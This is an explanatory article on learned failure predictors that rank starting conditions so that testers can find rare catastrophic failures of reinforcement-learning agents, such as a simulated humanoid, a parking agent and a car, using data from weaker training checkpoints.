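# Learned failure predictors for finding rare catastrophic failures of agents

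## Rare failures and the cost of finding them by random testing

A learned failure predictor is a statistical model that estimates, before a test begins, how likely an AI agent is to fail from a given starting point. It takes little computation to run, and it is useful when an agent fails so rarely that ordinary testing would probably miss the failures. Testers train the predictor on runs of weaker agents, usually earlier versions of the one they care about, because those fail more often and so provide more failures to learn from. They then test the agent itself, which takes much more time or computation, from the starting points the predictor rates as most dangerous. The method grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulated robots and cars.

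In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. An episode is one complete attempt at its task, from the starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. A test run is an episode that a tester uses to evaluate the agent. Test runs require the most resources, because someone has to operate a car or a robot, or a simulator has to compute the physics step by step.

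### A humanoid that must not fall

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the DeepMind paper that introduced the method, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used a simulated human body with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its joints to move). The agent's job is to keep the body standing. At each step, the agent receives 67 numbers describing joint angles, velocities and positions, and it earns more reward the higher the head is. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the head drops below 0.7 metres, which counts as a fall.

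The initial condition, x, is everything the tester can set before the run. For the humanoid, it is the body's starting pose. Uesato and colleagues took their poses from 100,000 recorded episodes of a separate agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each episode and every episode that ended in a fall. This gave about 60 million poses, so an agent under test would rarely start from one it had seen in training. The filter also kept out poses from which no agent could avoid falling, since a fall from one of these would reflect a flaw in the test. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, apply a similar rule when testing a parking agent, never placing a parked car in the space where the agent has to park.

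The variable z represents everything else that affects the outcome, which is randomness that the tester does not see or control. This randomness comes from both the agent's choices and the environment, so the same pose can end in a fall on one run and not on the next.

The outcome, c(x, z), is 1 if the humanoid falls and 0 if it does not, so a stumble with a recovery counts as 0. A fall here stands for a catastrophic failure, meaning an outcome that the tester is unwilling to accept even once. The tester chooses which outcomes count as catastrophic. For example, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted stepping into lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

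Two probabilities follow from these definitions:

- f∗(x) is the chance that the agent fails when it starts from x, taken over the randomness z. Each pose has its own value.
- p is the average of f∗(x) over the initial conditions that the agent will meet. It is the agent's overall failure rate, a single number.

The same overall failure rate p can come from different f∗. As an invented example, suppose that one pose in 10,000 is awkward, and that the humanoid falls from an awkward pose one time in eleven and never from any other. Then f∗ is 1/11 for the awkward poses and 0 elsewhere, and p is 1/110,000. A tester who knew which poses were awkward could expect a fall after about eleven runs. Suppose instead that every pose carries the same risk of 1 in 110,000. Then p is unchanged, but choosing poses does not help, because whether the humanoid falls depends only on z. A failure predictor estimates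 f∗, so it can help only to the extent that real agents resemble the first case.

### The arithmetic

Random testing, also called vanilla Monte Carlo, means drawing initial conditions from their usual distribution, running the agent from each and counting the failures. Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents this way, running each for five million episodes. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and the rates ranged from once in 60,000 to once in 180,000.

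If each run fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p random runs on average, here 110,000, but an unlucky tester will need more. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p runs.

| Random test runs | Chance of seeing no fall at all (p = 1/110,000) |
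|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% |
| 110,000 | 36.8% |
| 220,000 | 13.5% |
| 300,000 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 5.0% |

Training the agent took about 275,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 episodes, more than the training used, would still have about a one in fifteen chance of seeing no falls. Few evaluations run nearly that many. After 10,000 episodes, by far the most likely result is no falls, which is also what an agent that never falls would produce. Random testing in this experiment took 77 hours, on average, to produce a single fall.

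By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can claim with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Such a company needs a crash rate below one per 100 million miles, and they point out that it would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident of meeting it. For 95% confidence, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident.

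Random testing also makes it hard to tell which of several good agents is best. Uesato and colleagues used random runs to look for the most reliable of 50 checkpoints of the humanoid agent (copies saved at different points in training). By the end of the evaluation, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

Random testing can still be practical when failures are less rare or runs are inexpensive. In the same paper, a simulated racing car had a median failure rate of about one crash in 1,000 episodes, and random testing found a crash in 2.7 hours on average, which many teams could accept. The cost of finding a failure depends on both how rare it is and how much each run costs, so even a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs can be expensive to find on a physical robot.

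### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures happen

Uesato and colleagues distinguish between failure search and risk estimation. In failure search, the tester looks for an example of the agent failing, which developers can study, debug or feed back into training, and stops at the first failure. In risk estimation, the tester estimates the failure rate p, which somebody needs to decide whether to deploy the agent. Risk estimation succeeds if the estimate is close enough to the true rate with high enough probability. For the humanoid, estimating p to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took about 510,000 random runs.

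*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the field in much the same way. It uses the term "falsification" for the search for a failure, adds finding the most likely failure as a third task, and connects estimating failure probabilities with acceptance and certification.

Random testing both finds failures and estimates p, since the share of runs that fail is itself an estimate of p. If a tester starts the humanoid from awkward poses instead, falls will come sooner, but the share of those runs that end in a fall will be far higher than p and must be corrected before it can be used as a risk estimate. A search can also succeed quickly by finding a single fall of any kind and still leave the tester knowing very little about p, because an estimate of p goes wrong if the tests skip a whole class of falls. *Failure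 Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a drawback of falsification methods in general, which tend to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

Both jobs involve predicting failure before a run starts. Kenton and colleagues instead made predictions during a run, using the uncertainty across five agents' estimates of how well they would do to predict a fall into lava a few steps ahead, in time to ask a human for help.

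### Why older methods for rare events have little to climb

Engineers developed methods for estimating the odds of rare events long before there were learned agents. Most of these methods rely on a continuous score that shows how close a run came to failing. For two aircraft, the natural score is their distance at closest approach. If one simulated encounter passes with 3,000 feet to spare and another with 900, a search algorithm can use the difference to move toward more dangerous encounters, even though neither one failed.

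In the cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues describe in detail, the tester draws a batch of tests from an adjustable probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the tests that failed, and draws again. If no test in the batch failed, there is nothing to shift towards, and the estimated failure probability is zero. The usual remedy is to treat the worst tenth of the batch, say, as failures at first, then tighten the threshold each round until it reaches real failures. Subset simulation, another standard technique, similarly reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones.

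If the only score these methods get is whether the humanoid fell, there is a 99% chance that every run in a batch of 1,000 random poses scores 0. The runs are then all tied, so the algorithm can't select a worst tenth, and any threshold admits either the entire batch or only the genuine falls. The algorithm has to wait for genuine falls, which happen once in 110,000 episodes, so it is reduced to random testing. Uesato and colleagues estimate that the cross-entropy method would have needed significantly more than 300,000 episodes on the finished agent before it could fit a useful distribution.

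They argued this point but did not run the comparison. One objection is that the humanoid does have a continuous signal, the height of its head, and a tester could record the lowest point it reaches in each episode. Whether this would help depends on how the agent falls. If it often stumbles and recovers, the dips in head height may well guide a search towards the dangerous poses. If it stands firm in every episode until the one in which it topples, the score gives the search no more guidance than a record of whether the agent fell. So the case against the older methods is strong when the tester knows only whether each run failed, and weaker when a graded measure of danger is available.

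### Borrowing the signal from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues used the failures of earlier versions of an agent to predict where the finished version is likely to fail. A humanoid agent partway through its training falls much more often than the finished one, and its developers have usually recorded those episodes already. The tester trains a model, f, on these records to predict whether an episode ended in a fall, given the starting pose and some information about which version of the agent was acting. This model is a learned estimate of f∗. The tester then draws a large number of poses, scores them with f, and runs the finished agent only from those where f predicts a fall is most likely.

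Screening starting conditions with a learned predictor makes sense because scoring one is much faster than simulating it. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single simulator run can last tens of seconds, while its predictor scores a starting condition in about a millisecond. Testers can therefore reject thousands of candidates for every one they simulate.

The method assumes that the weaker agents in the training record fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If training has removed the old weaknesses and left one that no earlier version had, the predictor has no examples of it and will direct testing to the wrong poses. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption and say that their approach is insufficient where it does not hold.

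Uesato and colleagues released their paper in December 2018 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. They abbreviated their failure predictor to AVF. Software-testing researchers adopted the idea some years later and called the predictor a surrogate model because it takes the place of running the agent. In 2023 Biagiola and Tonella built INDAGO, which trains a classifier on the record of an agent's training, then alters starting conditions step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. Uesato and colleagues had only sampled starting conditions and ranked them. In *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), Bartlett, Liem and Panichella presented INDAGO-Nexus, which also searches for failures unlike those already found. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues replaced the classifier with a world model, a network that simulates the episode one step at a time and predicts from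 the simulation whether the agent will fail.

The three later papers all test a parking agent, a humanoid and a small self-driving car. These agents fail far more often than the 2018 humanoid. When Xu and colleagues re-ran recorded starting conditions with the finished agents, the parking agent failed in 1.4% of them, the humanoid in 6.6% and the car in 12.8%. At 1.4%, random testing finds a failure about every 70 runs. The later work can therefore show whether one predictor or search method beats another, but the 2018 humanoid is still the main evidence for failures as rare as one in 100,000.

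## Collecting training data from weaker agents

Training a failure predictor requires examples of failure, but a fully trained agent rarely fails. The 2018 humanoid fell once per 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes, forty times as many as its training took. At 77 hours per fall, this would take most of a year. A tester who already had 100 failures would also have little need for a predictor to find the first one.

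Suppose earlier checkpoints of the same agent fall once every 500 episodes. Running them for 50,000 episodes would produce 100 falls, less than a fifth of the number that already occurred during training. Uesato and colleagues call this use of less robust agents a continuation approach.

### The Driving and Humanoid domains

Uesato and colleagues tried the approach in two simulated domains, Driving and Humanoid. In Driving, the agent controls a racing car and earns reward for moving forward along the track without crashing. Humanoid is the standing task from the previous section.

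| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | Track shape, described by 12 numbers | Standing pose, taken from episodes without a fall |
| Catastrophic failure | Any collision with a wall | Head drops below 0.7 metres |
| Median failure rate of finished agents | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Training episodes kept for the predictor | Last 150,000 | Last 200,000 |

During training, the humanoid agent adds random noise to its actions so that it tries movements it would otherwise never make. The strength of this exploration noise ranges from 0.0 (no noise) to 0.4.

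The later papers use different humanoid and car simulations. In Biagiola and Tonella's, the humanoid has to walk for 300 steps without falling, and a small car steers from camera images and fails if it leaves the road.

### What to record

Uesato and colleagues record the initial condition, the outcome and a description of the agent for each episode. The description consists of the training step and the strength of the exploration noise, each divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. For example, a humanoid episode from halfway through training with noise of 0.1, a quarter of the maximum, would have the description (0.5, 0.25). When using the predictor to choose tests, the tester enters (1, 0), which describes a finished agent acting without noise.

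The training step only roughly indicates how good an agent is. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness does not rise steadily during training. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) had the same problem in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, an independent test of the method on a simulated car that has to brake before hitting an obstacle. The quality of their predictors varied widely with the training process, which they attribute to the agent's uneven progress. Limiting how much the agent could change at each update helped only a little. A tester could also record the agent's failure rate over its most recent episodes, which would show at least the larger drops in performance.

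When the log contains few failures, it can help to train the predictor on how close each episode came to failing. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents under simplified conditions. After they dropped the first 30% of each log, only 17 failures remained for the parking agent and 13 for the car. They trained predictors on a continuous score: how long the parking agent took, how near the humanoid's torso came to its height limits, and how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. Out of 100 initial conditions chosen with these predictors, the car failed in 10 and the humanoid in 12, compared with 3 each for predictors trained on pass/fail labels. The parking agent failed in 3 with either type of predictor. The humanoid's log still contained 318 failures, so a shortage of failures alone cannot explain the improvement.

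Xu and colleagues found the opposite with logs containing 132 to 836 failures. For all three agents, predictors trained on pass or fail ranked failures better, on average, than predictors trained on a continuous score. The continuous score is still worth saving, because it can't be reconstructed later from a pass-or-fail outcome. The same goes for the observations, actions and rewards at each step, which Xu and colleagues use to train their world model. The training loop already produces these, so saving them requires no extra simulator runs.

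Vardhan and Sztipanovits object that the 2018 predictor cannot use information from outside training, such as an expert's knowledge of dangerous situations or statistics from real roads. They instead propose fitting a probability distribution to the initial conditions of known failures from any source, and drawing new tests from it. However, they used no expert or real-world data to fit the distribution in their experiments, so the benefit of adding it remains untested.

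### Separating dangerous conditions from weak agents

Uesato and colleagues illustrate why weaker agents help with a simplified case, in which the failure probability is a product of two factors:

f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent)

Here g(x) measures how dangerous the initial condition x is, whichever agent is acting, and h(agent) measures how prone the agent is to failure, wherever it starts. If g is scaled to average 1 across all initial conditions, h is the agent's overall failure rate, p.

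As an invented example, take an awkward pose with g = 20 and an easy one with g = 0.5.

| | Overall failure rate (h) | Falls from the awkward pose | Falls from the easy pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Finished agent | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 220,000 |

The awkward pose is 40 times as dangerous as the easy one for both agents, so a tester can learn this ratio from the checkpoint and apply it to the finished agent.

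The tester can also estimate g from far fewer runs with the checkpoint. In N runs from the same pose, the expected number of failures is N × g × h. When failures are rare, the observed number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, so an estimate of g has a relative error of about 1/√(N × g × h). Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, whichever agent is used. From the awkward pose, the checkpoint produces 100 failures in about 2,500 runs, while the finished agent needs about 550,000. In general, an agent that fails r times as often lets the tester estimate g equally well from r times fewer runs, and here r is 220.

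The remaining factor, h for the finished agent, is hard to learn because that agent rarely fails, but the tester doesn't need it to choose tests. If the predictor overestimates h by a factor of ten, it will predict a fall in 1 of 550 runs from the awkward pose and 1 of 22,000 from the easy one. Both predictions are ten times too high, but the awkward pose still ranks first. The error matters only if someone treats the predictions as probabilities.

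This also explains how Biagiola and Tonella can predict failures without a description of the agent. Their logs contain only initial conditions and outcomes, so their predictor learns an average over all the agents in the log. If the two factors separate exactly, that average is g(x) multiplied by the average h, so it ranks initial conditions in the same order as g(x). This holds only if the developers drew initial conditions in the same way throughout training. If they started with easy conditions and moved on to hard ones, the weakest agents would have faced the easy conditions, making those conditions look more dangerous than they are. Recording a description of each agent may let the predictor correct for this.

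The formula can only be approximate for real agents. It must break down for very weak agents because a probability cannot exceed 1. With g = 20, for example, a checkpoint that fell in a quarter of its episodes would need a failure probability of 5 from the awkward pose. Training can also change which poses are dangerous, which leaves the log with stale labels, or recorded outcomes that no longer hold for the finished agent.

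### How much early training to discard

At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random and often fails regardless of where it starts. Biagiola and Tonella point out that these early failures don't help predict the finished agent's failures. For Humanoid, Uesato and colleagues kept only the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 episodes. Vardhan and Sztipanovits likewise trained their predictor only on the last phase of training.

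The cut-off largely determines whether the predictor learns the weaknesses of earlier or later versions of the agent. Suppose, for example, that an agent fails once in 500 episodes during the first 50,000 that the tester keeps, and once in 50,000 during the last 50,000. The first stretch contributes about 100 failures and the last contributes one. A later cut-off would leave failures more like those of the finished agent, but it would also discard most of them. Biagiola and Tonella had only 194 to 270 failures left for each of their main agents after removing the first 30% of each log.

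They tuned the cut-off by trying nine values between 5% and 80%. The best predictor was trained without the first 50% of the log for the parking agent, the first 30% for the car and the first 10% for the humanoid.

The way they chose among these values has a weakness. They scored each predictor on a random sample of the log that left out only the first 5% of training, so the winning cut-off was the best for predicting failures across nearly all of training and may not be the best for the finished agent. Scoring the predictors on fresh runs of the finished agent would avoid this, and is feasible if the agent fails in a few percent of runs. If it fails once in 110,000 runs, however, a few thousand fresh runs would probably contain no failures. The closest substitute is then a sample from the latest checkpoints that still fail often enough to score the predictors.

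### Whether to include noisy agents

Noisy copies of an agent fail more often than the agent itself, even late in training, when the agent is close to its final form. Testers can therefore collect failures from them without going back to much earlier checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues included noisy copies in the training data and gave the predictor the noise level as an input.

The drawback is that noise can cause failures unrelated to the initial condition. Biagiola and Tonella give this as one reason why a predictor trained on a log only approximates the true failure probability.

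How much harm this does depends on how the noise changes the risk of each pose. If it makes every pose riskier in the same proportion, it only raises h, and the tester gets more failures without harming the ranking. But if it adds a 5% chance of a fall from any pose, the checkpoint's risk in the example above would rise from 4% to about 9% for the awkward pose and from 0.1% to about 5.1% for the easy one. The awkward pose would still rank first, but it would look less than twice as dangerous as the easy one, when it is actually 40 times as dangerous. The predictor would need many more episodes to detect such a small difference reliably. It therefore makes sense to include mild noise but be wary of noise strong enough to knock the agent over by itself.

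### When training was harder than the test

Developers often train an agent on harder conditions than it will meet in use. Uesato and colleagues did this in the Driving domain, where fewer than 20 of the training tracks fell within the test distribution. Keeping only the episodes on those tracks would have left almost no data for training the failure predictor.

The alternative is to train the predictor on the hard tracks and then use it to rank the easier ones. Like weaker agents, hard tracks produce more failures per episode. This approach relies on the same features being dangerous on both hard and easy tracks. If most crashes in training happened on bends sharper than any in the test distribution, the predictor may have learned little about what makes an ordinary track risky. Running some saved checkpoints on tracks from the test distribution would provide the missing data, but would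 require new simulator runs.

### Keeping out impossible conditions

If no agent could succeed from some initial condition, every episode starting there would fail, and the predictor would learn to rank that condition near the top.

Uesato and colleagues' filter on the humanoid's starting poses guards against this. But discarding every episode that ended in a fall also removes poses that would have been hard but fair tests, because a better agent could have recovered from them.

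Biagiola and Tonella instead wrote rules for each simulator. A track may not cross itself or contain a turn of more than 170 degrees. The parking agent must start within a fixed area, so that it is never too close to the parked cars to manoeuvre. The humanoid's starting joint positions and velocities must each be within 0.03 of their standard values. Such rules are quick to check and also cover conditions that no agent has tried, which matters when a search algorithm generates new ones. The search used by Bartlett and colleagues repeatedly alters initial conditions and repairs any that become invalid.

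Rules can exclude only the impossible conditions that someone foresaw. To check for others, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training the agents on the initial conditions of the failures they had found, and the agents learned to succeed in all of them. This is good evidence that the tests were fair. Continued failure would have been harder to interpret, because the condition might have been impossible or the agent might have needed more training.

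## Building and checking the failure predictor

After collecting the data, the tester trains a predictor on it. Researchers have tried models ranging from a network that trains in five minutes to one that simulates the whole episode, and the more elaborate models have not always performed much better.

### A small network

For the Driving domain, Uesato and colleagues used a neural network with four layers of 32 units. It takes the 12 numbers that describe the track, plus the description of the agent, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Such a network has fewer than 4,000 weights.

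Training adjusts these weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each episode is the negative log of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If the network predicts a 1% chance of failure, the loss is 0.01 when the agent passes and 4.6 when it fails. The average loss over many episodes is lowest when the predictions match the true failure probabilities.

Biagiola and Tonella tried networks with one to four layers of 32 units. Four layers worked best for the parking agent and the car, and one layer worked best for the humanoid. They kept the network small because they had at most about 10,000 episodes per agent, each described by only 24 or 47 numbers, and a larger model could easily memorise them.

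### Giving rare failures enough weight

Failures are rare even in a training log. The parking data that Xu and colleagues used has 132 failures in 5,099 episodes, or 2.6%. A network that predicted 2.6% for every layout would have a low loss but could not rank the layouts by risk.

Biagiola and Tonella correct for this by multiplying each episode's loss by a weight:

weight = N / (2 × number of episodes with the same outcome)

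Here N is the total number of episodes. In the parking data, each failure would get a weight of 19.3 and each pass a weight of 0.51. One failure then counts as much as 38 passes, and failures and passes have equal total weight.

Weighting inflates the predictions but doesn't change how the network ranks the layouts. With these weights, a well-fitted network would score a layout with the average 2.6% risk at 50%, and a layout with a 10% risk at about 81%.

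Testers can get a similar effect by repeating failures in the training data (oversampling) or by dropping some of the passes (undersampling). In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Montero González also created extra failures by slightly altering recorded ones. Montero González rejected a common alternative, blending two failures into a new one, because a parking layout halfway between two difficult layouts may be easy.

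A tester who duplicates failures should first split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, copies of the same failure can end up in both sets, which inflates the predictor's test score because it has already seen those failures in training.

### Nearest neighbours for the rarest failures

Uesato and colleagues wanted a model for the 2018 humanoid that could make better use of a few recorded falls. To score a pose, the model finds the 32 most similar poses in the log and checks which were followed by a fall. A small learned layer first converts each pose into 16 numbers, so the model can learn which similarities matter for falling.

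Each neighbour gets a weight that depends on its distance d from the new pose:

w = exp(−d²/2)

The minus sign makes nearby poses count most. Without it, the most distant neighbours would dominate the prediction. The predicted chance of a fall is then

f = (b + sum of the weights of neighbours that fell) / (2b + sum of all the weights)

The number b is a pseudocount that the model learns during training. It acts like an imaginary fall and an imaginary pass, each with weight b. When the neighbours are close, their weights are much larger than b, and the prediction is roughly the share of them that fell. When they are all far away, their weights are almost zero, so the prediction is about b/(2b), or 1/2.

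As an invented example, suppose b = 0.1, one of the 32 neighbours fell, and all 32 are equally far from the new pose.

| Distance to the neighbours | Weight of each neighbour | Predicted chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 47.6% |

The evidence about falls is the same in every row, yet the prediction rises from 3.5% to nearly 50% as the pose becomes less familiar. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, a pose that scores near 50% would be among the first to be tested. Uesato and colleagues think this gives some protection against missing failures in regions that the log barely covers, but the tester may spend runs on poses that are unusual but harmless. Uesato and colleagues do not report how the four-layer network performed on the humanoid, so it is unclear how much the nearest-neighbour design helped.

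### Learning from near misses

For their logs with few failures, Biagiola and Tonella used a regressor, a model that predicts a continuous quantity. Their regressor was a neural network that predicted how close the agent came to failing, on a scale from 0 (failure) to 1. They trained it to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded value, giving more weight to episodes with uncommon values because most episodes are far from failure. They then looked for initial conditions with the lowest predictions.

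A regressor can only be as good as its measure of how close the agent is to failure. The car's distance from the centre of the road is a natural choice, because the car has to drift outwards before it leaves the road. Episode length, the measure for the parking agent, is less convincing. An agent that manoeuvres slowly and safely would appear close to failure, while one that parks quickly and almost hits another car would appear safe. This may be why the regressor helped with the car but not with the parking agent.

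### Other simple models

Engineers who work with slow simulations have long used statistical models to stand in for them. Xu and colleagues tested three of these, and students at Delft tried some newer alternatives on the parking agent:

- A polynomial model adds squares and products of the inputs. With 24 inputs, a second-degree model has 324 terms. The products can capture a risk that depends on a combination, such as a heading that is dangerous only from one side of the car park.
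- A radial-basis-function network places reference points among the initial conditions (25 for parking) and bases its prediction on how close a new condition is to each of them.
- Kriging fits a smooth surface to the recorded outcomes, relying most on nearby ones, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
- A Bayesian neural network, which Montero González used, replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Repeated predictions for the same condition then differ, and the spread indicates how uncertain the network is.
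- XGBoost builds a sequence of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Ramai (2025), in *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose it because it tends to do well on tables of data.
- A convolutional network is designed for images. Braszczyński (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, redrew each parking layout as a grid of 4 by 10 cells, because a plain list of numbers does not show which spaces are next to each other.

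### Imagining the episode

All these models go straight from the initial condition to the outcome. DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' world model, imagines the steps in between. It scores an initial condition as follows:

1. A network converts the initial condition into a starting internal state. The model has to begin this way because nobody has run the episode, so there are no observations to start from.
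2. The model draws part of the state at random, which allows the same initial condition to lead to different episodes.
3. A copy of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) predicts the next action. The copy learns by imitating the actions in the training log.
4. The model updates its state using the action and the initial condition. Because it receives the initial condition again at every step, the shape of the road is still available when an imagined car reaches a bend.
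5. The model predicts the chance that the episode ends at this step, and the chance of failure if it does. It then returns to step 3, until the episode has almost certainly ended or the time limit arrives.
6. The model imagines K episodes in this way and averages their scores.

To score one imagined episode, DreamTest weights each failure prediction by the chance that the episode ends at that step. In symbols, if d_t is the predicted chance of ending at step t for an episode that is still running, and y_t is the predicted chance of failure, then

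chance of ending at step t = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d_{t−1}) × d_t

score = sum over t of (chance of ending at step t) × y_t

Here is an invented episode with three steps. The last step takes whatever probability is left.

| Step | Chance of ending here if still running | Chance of ending here overall | Chance of failure if it ends here | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
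| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.090 |
| 3 | remainder | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The score is 0.225. Taking the highest failure prediction would give 0.9, even though the episode is unlikely to end at step 1. The weighting matters because Xu and colleagues train the failure prediction only on the final step of each recorded episode, so it means little at steps where the episode is unlikely to end.

The imagined episodes are rough. The copied policy accounts for 82% of the variation in the parking agent's actions and 64% of the variation in the car's actions, which depend on camera images. After 30 steps, the imagined movements of the humanoid and the car are only slightly more accurate than predicting the average recorded movement. The copy also learns from a log that mixes different versions of the agent, so it may not act exactly like the finished one. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy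 instead in future work. They argue that rough episodes are good enough as long as dangerous conditions still score higher than safe ones.

Training the world model takes about 20 minutes for the parking agent or the humanoid and an hour for the car, compared with less than 10 minutes for the small network.

### Judging a predictor before using it

A tester can check a predictor on episodes kept out of its training. Two measures are precision, the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall, the share of real failures that are correctly predicted. Biagiola and Tonella chose the network with the highest precision, provided its recall was at least 10%. A false alarm wastes a test run, whereas a missed failure matters less when the aim is just to find some failures. The chosen networks had a precision of 24% for the parking agent, 62% for the humanoid and 25% for the car.

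Precision and recall both depend on the threshold score above which the tester counts a condition as a predicted failure. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) removes the need to choose a threshold by averaging precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the failure rate. An AUPRC of 0.12 is therefore poor if 12% of conditions fail and good if 1% do.

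Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen pass. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 however rare failures are. This makes AUROC easy to compare between agents, but it can be misleading when failures are rare.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 initial conditions lead to failure. Predictor A ranks 500 passes first, then all 10 failures. Predictor B ranks 5 failures first and places the other 5 at random among the remaining conditions.

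| | AUROC | AUPRC | Failures in the first 50 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Predictor B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.001 | Usually 0 |

Predictor A has the better AUROC because 500 passes are only 5% of all passes. However, a tester with 50 runs would find no failures using Predictor A but would find one on the first run using Predictor B. Xu and colleagues' parking results show a milder version of this. The radial-basis-function network has a higher AUROC than the small network (0.708 against 0.684) but a lower AUPRC (0.039 against 0.061).

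When the outcome depends partly on chance, even a predictor that output the true failure probability for every episode would have an AUPRC below 1. AUPRC also covers the whole ranking, while a tester who picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates uses only the extreme top. A held-out set of 1,000 episodes provides little evidence about how the predictor behaves there.

### How the models compare

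Xu and colleagues compared their world model with five simpler models: the small network, a regressor, kriging, a polynomial model and a radial-basis-function network. The table shows each model's AUPRC averaged over ten ways of splitting the data, measured on new runs of the finished agents because some labels in the logs were stale.

| Agent | Random ranking (failure rate) | Best simple model | World model |
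|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 (small network) | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 (polynomial) | 0.198 |
| Car (DonkeyCar simulator) | 0.128 | 0.304 (polynomial) | 0.422 |

The world model has the highest average score for all three agents. For parking, its score is about nine times that of random ranking and twice that of the small network. But each parking test set contains only about 14 failures, and the score varies a lot between splits (standard deviation 0.063). For the humanoid, its lead over the polynomial model is small enough to be due to chance.

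Xu and colleagues also tested the models on initial conditions that differ from most of the training data.

| Shifted test set | Best simple model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, target spaces absent from training | 0.058 (radial basis) | 0.067 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 0.083 (polynomial) | 0.203 |
| Humanoid, the 20% of poses with the most unusual torso height | 0.231 (polynomial) | 0.298 |
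| Humanoid, the most unusual 5% | 0.303 (polynomial) | 0.327 |
| Car, the 20% of tracks with the most curvature | 0.329 (polynomial) | 0.475 |

The world model scores highest on all five sets, but its leads on the unseen parking spaces and the most unusual 5% of humanoid poses could be due to chance. On the unseen parking spaces, the small network has an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The humanoid and car sets are an easier test than the parking ones because they contain only the most extreme cases from ordinary random samples.

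The world model's advantage could come from learning from every step of the log or from simulating the episode before predicting failure. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from its encoding of the initial condition, without simulating the episode. AUPRC on the logged outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for the car and from 0.156 to 0.121 for parking, but barely changed for the humanoid, from 0.210 to 0.205.

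Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's starting pose and joint speeds largely determine whether it stays up, so imagining what follows adds little. A car's outcome depends on how it handles a series of bends. By this reasoning, a world model is most worth the extra computation when failures develop over the course of an episode. The world model's design also matters. Scoring the car by the highest failure prediction in each imagined episode gave only 0.217, and imagining one episode instead of several gave 0.283.

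Among the simple models, the small network does best for parking and the polynomial model does best for the other two agents. According to Xu and colleagues, a May 2026 preprint by Bartlett and colleagues compared five simple models on the same three agents and also found that the best one depends on the environment. These models take little compute to train, so a tester can try several on the same log.

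The Delft theses show that small networks can be improved on, at least for parking. Each thesis compares a new model with Biagiola and Tonella's network, both as a predictor and as a guide for the same kind of search. Searches guided by Biagiola and Tonella's network found an average of 15.0 failures each.

| Model | Precision (small network) | AUROC (small network) | Failures per search |
|---|---|---|---|
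| Bayesian neural network | 0.191 (0.110) | 0.703 (0.697) | 19.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.441 (0.099) | 0.820 (0.687) | 17.7 |
| Convolutional network | – | – | 25.8 |

A good score on held-out episodes does not guarantee a good search. XGBoost has much better prediction scores than the Bayesian network but found slightly fewer failures. One possible reason is that the search creates layouts unlike those in the held-out data. Another is that the scores are too high. Ramai describes splitting the data after oversampling, which could have put copies of the same failure in both the training and held-out data.

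### Choosing settings without running the agent

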